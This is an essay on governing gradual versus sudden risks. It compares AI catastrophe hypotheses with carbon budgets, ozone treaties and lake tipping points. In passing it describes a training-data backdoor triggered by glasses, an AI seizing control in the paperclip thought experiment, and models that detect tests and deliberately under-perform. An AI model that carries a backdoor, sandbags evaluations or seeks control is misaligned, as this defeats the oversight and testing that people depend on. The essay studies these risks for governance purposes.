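# Gradual and Sudden AI Risks: What Each Implies for the Design of Governance

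## What makes a risk gradual or sudden

A risk is gradual if its harm grows in small steps, none of them decisive by itself, and sudden if its harm is small until some point and then becomes very large within a short time. This difference determines how long a government, company or treaty body has to notice a problem and act on it. AI researchers describe dangers of both kinds, from a slow weakening of the institutions people rely on to an abrupt seizure of control by a powerful AI system.

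Carbon dioxide is the usual example of a gradual risk. One car journey makes no measurable difference to the climate, but warming depends roughly on the stock (the total emitted so far), not only on the flow (the amount added each year). A lower flow still adds to the total, which is why climate policy uses carbon budgets.

In a nuclear chain reaction, each atom that splits releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. If each split causes fewer than one further split on average, the reaction dies out. If the average is above one, the reaction grows exponentially, and in a bomb it releases nearly all its energy in about a millionth of a second. A small change in the amount or arrangement of the material can turn the first outcome into the second.

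In *The Precipice* (2020), a book on dangers to humanity's survival, the philosopher Toby Ord compares nuclear weapons with climate change. He writes that nuclear weapons pose "a small risk of sudden and precipitous catastrophe", while climate change is "a gradual, continuous process, with a delayed onset" (quoted in Atoosa Kasirzadeh, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, 2024). Ord thinks some level of climate catastrophe is assured, and that the main uncertainty is how bad it will be. He also argues that responsibility differs, because a handful of powerful actors control nuclear weapons, whereas warming results from small choices by everyone in the world.

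Whether a risk is gradual or sudden depends on how quickly the harm arrives, not on how large the risk is. In *The Precipice revisited* (2024), Ord judged that climate risk was falling because of progress on emissions and better knowledge of how strongly the climate responds to them. He also judged that nuclear risk had risen since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Neither change affected how quickly the harm would arrive.

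Whether even nuclear war counts as sudden depends on which part of it one measures. Kasirzadeh lists the build-up of nuclear weapons, which happens over decades, alongside greenhouse gases as a gradual threat, since each addition raises global tension a little. Leaders would then have only minutes to decide on a launch, according to the Wall Street Journal's *One Nuclear War Can Ruin the Whole Climate* (2025). In the article's worst case, most of the deaths would come later, from starvation, as a cooler climate ruined harvests.

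### Four things that can be gradual or sudden

At least four parts of a risk can develop at different speeds: the cause, the harm, people's awareness of the risk, and the loss of the ability to reverse course.

A gradual change can cause sudden harm. On 6 May 2010, leading US stock indices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, temporarily erasing almost $1 trillion in market value. One large sell order set off further selling by high-frequency trading algorithms. Ze Shen Chin (2025) points out in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that the collapse took minutes but followed a move to automated trading that had taken years.

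A sudden cause can also go unnoticed until much later. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes data poisoning, in which an attacker slips harmful examples into an AI system's training data. The attacker needs to do this only once. In one demonstration, researchers built a face-recognition system that accepted anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses as an authorised user. Such a system behaves normally until someone puts the glasses on, so the owner may have no reason to look for a fault.

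Attention can lag even when a threat is in plain view, so *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) treats the growth of a threat and the attention it receives as separate variables. AIDS spread gradually and killed Americans for years before the Reagan administration began to treat it as a full-blown health crisis. The death of the film star Rock Hudson in 1985 brought sudden official attention.

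Official terminology does not always distinguish speed from surprise. UNDRR's *Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction*, the glossary of the UN's disaster-risk office, defines a sudden-onset disaster as one that starts with a hazardous event that "emerges quickly or unexpectedly". The "or" means that an event can qualify by being unexpected, even if it develops slowly, as when a reservoir wall fails after weakening for twenty years without an inspection.

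Once prevention has failed, reversibility matters most, and the speed of a harm is a poor guide to it. The 2010 crash reversed within half an hour. The military coup in Chile on 11 September 1973, which Chin offers as a precedent for an abrupt loss of control to AI, was also fast, but it ended 46 years of democratic rule and 17 years of dictatorship followed. Harm can also gradually become harder to reverse. Boin and colleagues give the example of antibiotics, where years of overprescription have built up resistance in some bacteria, although no single prescription was decisive.

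The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), also separates speed from reversibility. It lists both "high velocity" and "difficult or impossible to reverse" among the characteristics that contribute to a systemic risk. It describes a high-velocity risk as one that can materialise rapidly, "potentially outpacing mitigations". This description is useful because it measures speed against the time a response takes. By that measure, a harm that develops over two years is sudden for an institution that needs five years to respond.

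### Two hypotheses about catastrophe from AI

Kasirzadeh applies the contrast to existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. In most earlier writing on such risks from AI, the catastrophe was one overwhelming event. Ord even defined a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" and not a combination of events that is bad in sum. That definition rules out a slow existential catastrophe regardless of the evidence.

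Under the *decisive hypothesis*, existential risk from artificial superintelligence (AI whose abilities surpass those of humans) is the possibility of "abrupt large-scale events" that either lead to humanity's extinction or "cause an unrecoverable decline" in its potential.

The *accumulative hypothesis* is that existential risks from AI result from "smaller, lower-severity disruptions" that build up. These disruptions gradually weaken systemic resilience, the capacity of a society's systems to absorb shocks, "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

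Kasirzadeh names three differences between the two pathways:

- **Source of disturbance.** In the decisive case it is a single superintelligence. In the accumulative case many AI systems each create local disruptions.
- **Pattern of spread.** A superintelligence reaches into every part of the world system, so its effects cascade quickly through the whole. The smaller disruptions travel along selective paths, through particular clusters of economic, political or military systems.
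- **Course of development.** The decisive path accelerates at once and in one direction. On the accumulative path disruptions interact and wear down resilience, so that each new shock is harder to correct.

A thought experiment illustrates the decisive path. A superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips acquires computing power, which makes it better at acquiring more, and nothing in the process stops it. Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a scenario set in 2040. Fabricated media have degraded public debate, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, unrest spreads, governments can no longer coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

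The accumulative hypothesis is a mixed case because the cause is slow but the final collapse is fast. Gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation, needs no collapse. Under the accumulative hypothesis, the event that triggers the collapse may be modest. Protecting the power grids would remove one trigger but leave a fragile society vulnerable to others.

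Kasirzadeh recommends different institutions for each path. Decisive risks would come under central control, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation. A network of bodies would handle accumulative risks by monitoring particular sectors and sharing data, much as financial regulators track systemic risk. These bodies would have to detect when accumulated disruption nears a critical level. Kasirzadeh does not say where that level is, which is a serious gap because the network needs a definite threshold to act on.

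In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for containing only feedback that makes things worse, and for depicting societies that slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. This slightly overstates the problem in Kasirzadeh's paper, which includes a zigzag in its diagram of the accumulative path to allow for local recoveries, and mentions negative feedback that can contain an escalating process for a while. But organised resistance plays almost no part in the paper's 2040 story before the power goes out, and past technological upheavals give little reason to expect such passivity.

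If people do resist, a slow build-up may branch, reverse or jump. Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of an AI breakthrough could set off an abrupt social conflict before the breakthrough arrives, and calls this a "social singularity". If so, a gradual risk could trigger sudden conflict once people notice it.

### A classification that leaves out speed

Chin instead describes six catastrophic AI risks, including sudden and gradual loss of control, along seven dimensions. Speed is not one of the dimensions, so Chin has to distinguish these two risks by other features.

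| Dimension | What it asks | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does anyone mean the harm? | Variable | Unintentional |
| Competency | Does the AI succeed at something unwanted, or fail at something wanted? | Competent | Variable or competent |
| Entity | Do humans or AIs act? | AI | Variable |
| Polarity | Does one agent cause it, or several together? | Single agent | Multi-agent |
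| Linearity | Is the causal path direct, or full of feedback and cascades? | Linear | Non-linear |
| Reach | Does the harm stay with those involved, or spill over to others? | Internalized | Internalized |
| Order | Is it a direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier one? | First-order | Variable or first-order |

The double entries reflect an inconsistency in Chin's paper. The detailed discussion leaves competency and order open for gradual loss of control, but the closing summary specifies both. The paper consistently classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, involving many agents and following a non-linear path.

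The "linear" label for the sudden case is harder to accept, because each gain in computing power in the paperclip story helps produce the next, and Chin's account of non-linear paths includes feedback loops. Gradual risks are not always non-linear either. Chin rates the environmental harm from AI's energy use as linear, although it builds up continuously and no single event triggers it.

The classification is more helpful for deciding where to intervene. For sudden loss of control, Chin places most measures upstream, at the developer, such as halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research. Upstream measures work poorly for gradual loss of control, because the abilities that displace workers are the same ones that customers want. Much of the response then has to happen downstream, by managing how society absorbs AI and helping people who lose their jobs meet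 their needs.

### Models, tests and triggers

Upstream measures rely on terms such as *frontier model*, which means one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A model can stop being a frontier model without changing, because better ones appear. Frontier developers are the main audience of the European Commission's Code, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects these companies to test and secure their models.

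A *capability evaluation* is a test of what an AI model can do, including dangerous things such as helping someone make a biological weapon. These tests can underestimate a model's abilities. Testers may fail to elicit everything the model can do, and the Code also warns that a model may detect a test and deliberately under-perform. A *safeguard* is a measure that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or protecting its files against theft.

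A *threshold* is the level at which harm, or the chance of harm, rises sharply. A *trigger* is the measured level at which a response agreed in advance must start, and it is usually set below the threshold. The gap between them depends on the *lead time*, the time needed to put the response in place once a measurement has met the trigger. If a model's score on a dangerous skill rises by 5 points a month and the safeguards take four months to build, the trigger has to be at least 20 points below the threshold, plus a margin for errors in the test. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes safety margins in an example framework for developers, along with trigger points for lighter and fuller evaluations throughout development and deployment.

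International action takes years. Scientists proposed in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals common in refrigerators, might destroy the ozone layer. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to phase them out, and it took effect in 1989. A slow hazard can allow fifteen years, which in theory makes it easier to manage than a sudden one. In practice, according to *Progress, traditions and future directions in research on disasters involving slow-onset hazards*, warnings often go unheard and authorities delay responding until the impacts are needlessly expensive to reverse.

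## Budgets for harms that accumulate

When harm depends on how much of something has accumulated, adding to it more slowly delays the harm but does not prevent it. Total CO2 emissions grew by only 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% a year in the decade before, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). The accumulated amount kept rising because people still added more than 40 billion tonnes a year. Fossil fuel emissions will probably fall by 0.4%, or about 0.15 billion tonnes, in 2026, partly because the Iran conflict has cut oil use. Total emissions that year, including those from deforestation, will still reach about 43.3 billion tonnes.

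### Why the total needs a cap

The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 warms the planet by about 0.45 °C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. The relationship is nearly linear, so five more years at the present rate of 43.3 billion tonnes a year would add about 0.1 °C. Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C* reports that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) gives the same figure for the rise in peak warming.

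Capping annual emissions alone would not stop this. If the world halved its emissions tomorrow and held them there, warming would continue at almost 1 °C a century. Temperature stabilises only when net emissions reach zero, at a level that depends mainly on how much CO2 people have emitted by then. A temperature limit therefore implies a limit on total CO2 emissions.

Timing still matters, but only because it affects the total. Rogelj, Forster and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating and tracking the remaining carbon budget for stringent climate targets*, point out that a tonne of carbon dioxide adds to warming whether it is emitted today or tomorrow, and that higher emissions now mean faster cuts later. Suppose 150 billion tonnes remain and emissions fall in a straight line from 43.3 billion a year to zero. The decline can take about seven years. If the world waits one year before starting,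 the decline can take only about five.

Exceeding a carbon budget is hard to undo. Warming would stop at net zero but would not reverse, so reversing it would require permanently removing the excess CO2 from the air. According to the Global Carbon Project, new removal technologies (not counting tree planting) currently remove less CO2 in a year than fossil emissions add in 30 minutes.

### Deriving the remaining carbon budget

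The remaining carbon budget is the amount of CO2 that people can still emit while keeping warming below a chosen limit. Rogelj and colleagues calculate it like this:

Remaining budget = (temperature limit − warming so far − future warming from other gases − delayed warming) ÷ warming per tonne − allowance for missing feedbacks

"Other gases" includes methane and nitrous oxide. It also covers the warming caused by cleaner air, because sulphur pollution reflects sunlight. Delayed warming is warming that would still occur after CO2 emissions stopped, and the IPCC's central estimate for it is zero. The feedbacks are processes that climate models leave out or represent poorly, such as carbon release from thawing permafrost.

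For a limit of 1.5 °C, with recent estimates of each term, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Human activity had warmed the planet by 1.24 °C on average over 2016–2025. This leaves 0.26 °C.
2. Other gases will probably add 0.10 °C. This leaves 0.16 °C for CO2.
3. At 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, 0.16 °C corresponds to about 356 billion tonnes, counted from the middle of that decade.
4. People emitted about 213 billion tonnes between the middle of the decade and its end, and feedbacks take another 7 billion. About 136 billion tonnes remain from the start of 2026.

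Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) puts the remaining carbon budget for a 50% chance of staying below 1.5 °C at 130 billion tonnes of CO₂. The Global Carbon Project's newest figure, published in November 2026, is 150 billion tonnes, which would last about three and a half years at emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes a year.

The result depends heavily on the warming per tonne. The same calculation leaves only 34 billion tonnes at the top of the IPCC's likely range, 0.63 °C, and 373 billion at the bottom, 0.27 °C. The budget could also be around 200 billion tonnes larger or smaller, depending on how deeply countries cut other gases. A government that wants better odds has to plan for less favourable values. For an 83% chance of success, Climate Change Tracker gives a budget of 30 billion tonnes, which is less than one year's emissions. Even that figure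 allows only for uncertainty in the warming per tonne.

The budget is therefore partly a political choice. RealClimate (2021), a blog by climate scientists, identifies two value judgements that any carbon budget requires: which level of warming to avoid, and how likely success should be. The choice of warming level greatly changes the size of the budget. In its previous edition, the Global Carbon Project estimated 170 billion tonnes for 1.5 °C (roughly 4 years of emissions), 525 billion for 1.7 °C (12 years) and 1,055 billion for 2 °C (25 years).

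Budgets also change when scientists revise their inputs. The 130-billion-tonne estimate did not shrink over a year in which the world emitted about 42 billion tonnes, because human-caused warming had risen less than researchers expected. Revising the warming estimate by only 0.02 °C changes the budget by about 44 billion tonnes, or about a year of emissions. Rogelj and colleagues found that the choice of method for measuring global temperature could shift the budget by over 400 billion tonnes, more than twice what now remains for 1.5 °C.

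These revisions do not undermine the case for a cap, since every plausible value still requires emissions to reach net zero, but they make it difficult to hold anyone to an exact number. The straight line also describes only the planet's average temperature, and the IPCC does not rule out tipping points in parts of the climate system, such as the Antarctic ice sheet.

### Turning a number into a constraint

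A global total constrains emitters only if someone measures their emissions, divides the total among them, tightens the limits and penalises those who exceed them. The EU's emissions trading system, which began in 2005, does all of this for power stations, factories and some transport. Each operator measures and reports its emissions every year, and an independent verifier checks the report. The operator must then hand over one allowance for every tonne it emitted. It gets allowances free, at auction or from other companies, and the total supply falls each year. An operator that falls short pays a fine of at least €100 a tonne and must still hand over the missing allowances, so that companies cannot pay the fine instead of staying within the cap.

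Emissions are harder to measure for the whole world than for one power station. The Global Carbon Project's projection for fossil emissions in 2026 ranges from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%, so even the direction of change is uncertain. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) explains that the project also raised its historical estimates by about 0.3 billion tonnes a year, twice the fall projected for 2026, largely because new research indicates that cement reabsorbs less CO2 than scientists had thought.

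Self-reported figures need an outside check, which for some gases can come from measurements of the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical that destroys ozone, had been rising for several years, although countries had declared almost no production and so appeared to comply fully. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

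Such checks need money long after the original alarm fades. The Antarctic ozone hole was recently among the smallest in decades, but the World Meteorological Organization warns that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing, as Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports.

Allocation causes the most political trouble, because physics determines the total but not how to divide it. Dividing 150 billion tonnes equally among about 8.2 billion people would give each person 18 tonnes. The average American, who emits roughly 14 tonnes a year from fossil fuels, would use that up in little more than a year, while the average Indian, at around 2 tonnes, would take eight or nine. Sharing by current emissions would favour rich countries, and counting past emissions would leave some of them with nothing. Each rule can be defended, and governments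 tend to prefer the one that favours them.

### Montreal and Paris

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 and the Paris Agreement of 2015 both address harm from gases that build up in the atmosphere. Their rules differ considerably:

| | Montreal Protocol | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Production and consumption of listed chemicals | Global warming |
| Allocation | Common schedules, with later dates for developing countries | Each government chooses its own target |
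| Verification | National reports on production and trade, plus air monitoring | National reports, which experts review |
| Tightening | Members can vote to speed up a schedule, and the vote binds all of them | Governments submit new targets every five years |
| Penalties | No trade in the listed chemicals with countries outside the treaty; members in breach can lose treaty privileges | A committee that offers help but cannot punish |

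In 2016 governments extended the Montreal system, through the Kigali Amendment, to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced the earlier chemicals in refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Almost all members have met their first HFC targets, and world production and consumption peaked in 2023, according to the UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100. But the commission also notes that factories that use some of the older chemicals as ingredients for other products emit more of them than experts had expected.

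The Paris Agreement has done much less to keep the world within its budget. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that UNEP now considers a temporary breach of 1.5 °C "inevitable". National plans would deliver at most a third of the cuts needed by 2035. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7 °C of warming by 2100 under current policies. If every government met its targets for 2030 and 2035, the figure would be 2.6 °C.

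Those two projections differ by only about 0.1 °C, so even if penalties secured perfect compliance with the 2030 and 2035 targets, they would avoid little warming. The larger problem is that governments choose their own targets, and nothing requires the combined emissions to fit the global budget. Scientists can calculate that budget from the temperature limit in the Paris Agreement, but the agreement doesn't include a way to divide it among countries.

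Copying the Montreal Protocol's rules would probably not have solved this. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave rich countries binding emission targets, but the United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew when it was on course to miss its target. States can refuse to join a strict treaty, or leave it, if compliance costs too much.

Compliance was much cheaper under the Montreal Protocol. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and some of them could profit from selling the substitutes. The treaty also set up a fund that lowered the cost for developing countries. For HFCs, the fund has approved plans in 91 countries totaling US$174.5 million, an average of less than $2 million per country. Fossil fuels, by contrast, supply most of the world's energy, and some national economies depend on selling them.

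The success with HFCs shows that governments can accept binding limits on a greenhouse gas. But HFCs have both good rules and available substitutes, so this case cannot show how much each contributed. Most plausibly, the two reinforce each other. Cheap substitutes persuade governments to accept strict rules, and strict rules give companies a reason to develop better substitutes. Fossil fuels may be moving in this direction. Carbon Brief reports that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the extra emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause, though this is not yet enough for a lasting decline.

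### Would a budget work for AI?

The carbon budget already covers one of AI's harms. Power stations that supply data centres emit CO2, which counts towards the budget like any other CO2 emissions.

Gradual disempowerment is much harder to budget for. Carbon budgets are possible because emissions can be measured in a common unit and traced to a source, and their effects add up. Scientists also know roughly how accumulated emissions relate to the harm, and the harm develops slowly enough to leave time for correction. A budget for AI's influence over human affairs would need all five conditions.

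A budget needs a unit, and computing power is probably the easiest AI quantity to count, since large data centres are few and visible. But the same number of operations can be used to predict the shape of a protein or to decide thousands of benefit claims. Better algorithms also get more out of each operation, so AI's influence could keep growing under a fixed cap on computing power.

A cap on the number of deployed agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) would not necessarily limit how much work AI does, because the number depends on how engineers arrange the software. An insurer could use one agent to settle 10,000 claims a day or 10,000 agents to settle one each. A cap would push it towards the first arrangement, and AI would still settle every claim.

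The share of decisions delegated to AI is the closest of these measures to the harm itself, but the hardest to define. To establish that AI decides 30% of a bank's loan applications, a regulator would have to decide how many small overdrafts equal one mortgage. It would also need a rule for cases where an employee approves the AI's recommendation after ten seconds. If those count as human decisions, the bank can meet any cap by hiring a few people to approve recommendations with little review.

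This share also differs from a stock of CO2, because the bank could in principle return every application to its staff tomorrow. But the bank's dependence on automation accumulates. After ten years, it may have no experienced loan officers left to review the applications. A budget would need to count that lost capacity as well as the decisions.

The harm from delegating a task to AI also depends on which other tasks have been delegated. If AI approves loans and human auditors check a sample, or people approve the loans and AI audits them, people can still catch a systematic error. A bank that delegates both tasks loses that check entirely. A budget that counted a fixed amount of harm for each task would therefore understate the danger of delegating both. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, because the disruptions it describes interact and make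 one another harder to correct.

Tracing contributions would be difficult but possible. The Global Carbon Project can attribute 32% of fossil emissions to China partly because fuel leaves records at mines, ports and tax offices. With AI, one company may train a model, a second may build it into a recruitment tool, and a third may use the tool to reject applicants. The law could assign the whole contribution to the company that uses the tool, much as the EU charges a factory for its emissions no matter who buys its products. Enforcement would be weaker where people run freely downloadable models on their own machines. Regulators would also have no equivalent of atmospheric monitoring, which can detect a factory's unreported emissions from far away because they mix into the air.

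Nobody has an AI equivalent of the estimate that every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 causes 0.45 °C of warming, so any cap on total delegation to AI would rest on judgement. Harm may not even rise steadily with delegation, because some delegation is beneficial, as when software spots a tumour that a tired radiologist would have missed.

That is a serious weakness, but the Montreal Protocol suggests a budget can still work despite it. In 1987 governments agreed only to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They adopted a full phase-out in 1990 and brought its date forward in 1992. A regulator could similarly start with a rough cap on delegation in one field, such as criminal sentencing, and tighten it as evidence arrived.

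This approach depends on having time to correct the first attempt. Global CO2 emissions rarely change by more than a few per cent in a year, so a review every five years, as under the Paris Agreement, can at least keep up with the changes. AI adoption could move much faster. If AI made 5% of the decisions in some field at the time of one review and its share doubled every year, it would make 80% of them four years later, a year before the next review.

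## Limits for harms that begin at a threshold

A budget that regulators revisit every five years offers little protection if most of the harm can occur between two reviews. When harm begins at a threshold, regulators can instead set a limit below it. Reaching that limit triggers a response prepared in advance. How well this works depends partly on the kind of threshold.

Physics fixes some thresholds. A bare sphere of plutonium-239 can sustain a chain reaction at about 10 kg, and one of uranium-235 at about 50 kg. Less is enough if the metal is denser, or if something around it reflects escaping neutrons back in. But for any given arrangement, the threshold is the same whatever has happened to the metal before. The chain reaction also dies out if the metal goes back below the threshold. At Los Alamos in 1946, the physicist Louis Slotin accidentally let a reflector drop onto a plutonium core,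 which set off a chain reaction. He pulled the reflector away and the core was back below the threshold within seconds, but the burst of radiation killed him nine days later.

At a tipping point, a slowly changing system moves quickly to a different state. Where that point lies depends on other conditions in the system, which may also be changing, and returning to just below it may not restore the old state. Shallow lakes are the classic example.

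### How a lake flips

A shallow lake with little phosphorus usually has clear water and plants growing on the bottom. Phosphorus from fertiliser, manure and sewage feeds algae, which cloud the water and shade out the plants. Dead algae sink and rot, using up oxygen, and sediment without oxygen releases stored phosphorus, which feeds more algae. The ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues proposed that such feedbacks give shallow lakes two stable states, one clear and one turbid.

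Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*, analysed the problem with a model that tracks only the phosphorus in the water. In simplified units, as in the software guide *The pde2path add-on toolbox p2pOC* (2015), the equation is:

dP/dt = k − bP + P²/(1 + P²)

P is the amount of phosphorus in the water, and dP/dt is how fast it changes. The load, k, is the phosphorus arriving from the land. The lake loses phosphorus at the rate bP, as water flows out and particles settle. The last term is the phosphorus that the sediment releases. It is close to zero in a clean lake, rises steeply at intermediate values of P, and then levels off.

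The lake settles where gains and losses balance. With b = 0.52, that happens at these levels:

| Load (k) | Phosphorus as the load rises | Phosphorus as the load falls again after a flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 0.04 | 0.09 | 1.25 |
| 0.06 | 0.17 | 1.37 |
| 0.07 | 0.24 | 1.42 |
| 0.08 | 1.47 | 1.47 |

A sevenfold increase in the load, from 0.01 to 0.07, raises phosphorus by only 0.22. At a load of about 0.0735, the clear state disappears, and phosphorus climbs from 0.31 to 1.44 with almost no further increase in the load.

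Suppose the local authorities then cut the load to 0.04, at which the lake used to be clear. Phosphorus falls only to 1.25, because the sediment now releases about 15 times as much as arrives from the land. The water clears only when the load drops below 0.0196, which is 73% lower than the load at which the lake flipped. This is hysteresis, which means that undoing a change requires going back further than the point where it began.

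Whether a lake has a tipping point, and whether it can recover after crossing it, depends on b, the rate at which the lake loses phosphorus. If b is above about 0.65, there is no tipping point, and phosphorus rises and falls smoothly with the load. Between 0.5 and 0.65, the lake can flip to a turbid state and flip back if the load falls far enough. Below 0.5, a turbid lake stays turbid even if the load falls to zero, and restoring it takes some further treatment, such as chemicals that bind the phosphorus in its sediment. Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock call these three types of lake reversible, hysteretic and irreversible. A manager who cannot tell whether b is 0.49 or 0.51 does not know whether reducing the load could restore a turbid lake.

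More detailed models also show hysteresis. In *Critical phosphorus loading of different types of shallow lakes*, Janse, Domis and colleagues used a model that includes water plants, algae and a simplified food web. They note that the phosphorus load at which a lake recovers is often lower than the load that made it turbid.

At Shagawa Lake in Minnesota, a new wastewater plant cut phosphorus inputs by 80% in 1973. By 1981 the lake still lacked oxygen because of phosphorus from its sediment, according to the Resilience Alliance, a research network. Eight years without recovery does not prove hysteresis, since a very slow recovery would look the same, but the practical problem for people who use the lake is the same either way. Phosphorus in farm soils can delay recovery much longer. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium* describes work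 by the ecologist Stephen Carpenter on a lake surrounded by soil so rich in phosphorus that cleaner water is unlikely without large changes in how people manage it.

### Shocks below the tipping point

A lake can also flip before the load reaches 0.0735. At a load of 0.06, the clear lake settles at a phosphorus level of 0.17, with an unstable balance point at 0.50. If a storm washes in enough fertiliser to push phosphorus past 0.50, it keeps rising to 1.37, even after the load returns to normal. The lake can therefore absorb a shock of 0.33, compared with 0.56 at a load of 0.04 and only 0.16 at 0.07. As the load slowly rises, this margin shrinks while the water still looks clear.

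Repeated shocks reduce the margin further, as Meyer, Hoyer-Leitzel and colleagues (2018) showed with a model fishery in *Quantifying resilience to recurrent ecosystem disturbances using flow-kick dynamics*. Without fishing, the stock recovers to 100,000 tonnes from any level above 20,000 tonnes. If boats take 12,000 tonnes every three months, the stock settles between about 73,000 and 85,000 tonnes. If they take 40,000 tonnes every ten months, it collapses, although the average catch is 48,000 tonnes a year in both cases. While the quarterly catch continues, the threshold for collapse is 54,000 tonnes, so a manager who still uses the original figure of 20,000 will badly overestimate how safe the fishery is.

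Those two catches would count equally under an annual budget. That is reasonable for carbon dioxide, where the total matters far more than the timing, but it can be disastrous near a tipping point.

Poor monitoring adds to the danger. *Ecological and Social Dynamics in Simple Models of Ecosystem Management* (Carpenter, Brock and Hanson, 1999) connects a lake model to simulated people who decide how much to pollute. In one version, people could pay for the latest data or use a free average of older readings. The share who paid was generally falling just before an outbreak of very high phosphorus. Phosphorus had been building up in the sediment, and one large input then set off the outbreak. Changing the price of information altered how often outbreaks occurred but never eliminated them. The models were meant as metaphors, not forecasts for real lakes, but the result suggests why a long quiet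 period can be a bad reason to stop measuring.

Lakes do not always follow the theory. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) examined long records of plant and animal plankton from nine lakes. Of the 18 series, only four showed the full pattern of a tipping point, including signs of hysteresis. Some of the others changed abruptly for different reasons, such as a sudden change in conditions. A manager who sees an abrupt change therefore cannot assume that a tipping point caused it or that it will be hard to reverse.

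### Early-warning signals

Near a tipping point, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down. In the lake model with b = 0.52, a small disturbance to the clear lake shrinks by half in 1.4 units of time at a load of 0.01, 3.4 at 0.06, 7.2 at 0.07 and about 20 at 0.073.

Slower recovery is visible in ordinary monitoring data. Each reading resembles the previous one more closely because the effects of the last disturbance have not worn off, and the readings also vary more widely as disturbances accumulate. Much of the appeal of these signals is that people can detect them without an equation describing the lake.

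The best evidence for early warning signals comes from an experiment in Wisconsin, where ecologists gradually added predatory fish to a lake until its food web changed. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026) reports that the signals appeared more than a year before the shift was complete. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes sediment from another lake that contains traces of "flickering", in which the water alternated between clear and turbid for years before it stayed turbid. In both cases, though, researchers knew there was a shift to look for.

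O'Brien and colleagues ran a harder test that included records with no tipping point. They processed the data in the ways that gave each method its best chance of detecting a tipping point, but most indicators still did no better than a coin toss. The best group of methods, which combined data on several kinds of plankton, had a 59% chance of classifying a monthly record correctly and 71% for a yearly record. The uncertainty ranges for both figures include 50%.

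A machine-learning model called EWSNet detected 92% of the approaching transitions in monthly data, but it correctly cleared only 20% of the records without one. If it were used on 100 lakes, 15 of them heading for a tipping point (roughly the proportion in the study's data), it would raise about 82 alarms, and about 14 would be right. When the data were scaled differently, the model correctly cleared 77% of the records without a transition but missed 88% of the transitions.

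More data will not prevent all of these errors. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the signals despite having no tipping point. A single large shock, such as the storm in the lake example, can also flip a system without slowing down beforehand.

Even a correct warning may come too late. Contamin and Ellison (2009) tested six indicators on a lake model and identified inertia, meaning how quickly the lake responds to a change in management, as a key factor in whether a warning is useful. If a lake takes ten years to respond to cleaner farming, a warning one year ahead mainly gives people time to prepare for the damage. Early-warning signals are therefore a reason to examine a system more closely, but they should not be the only trigger for an expensive response.

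### Cooperation with and without a known threshold

Uncertainty about a threshold also affects whether people cooperate to avoid crossing it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* with 40 groups of ten students at the University of Magdeburg.

Each student had €11 to spend on up to 20 poker chips for the group. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each, representing cheap emission cuts and expensive removal of carbon dioxide from the air, respectively. Each member received €0.05 for every chip the group contributed. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost a further sum, usually €15. The students had a separate €20 reserve so that nobody would end up owing money. They first proposed a group target and made individual pledges, neither of which was binding, and then chose their contributions.

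Eight of ten groups avoided the catastrophe when they knew the threshold was 150 chips. Another ten groups knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, and all ten succeeded. For a third set of ten, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a computerised wheel picked it after the students had contributed. None of those groups avoided the catastrophe, and neither did any of the ten groups that faced both kinds of uncertainty.

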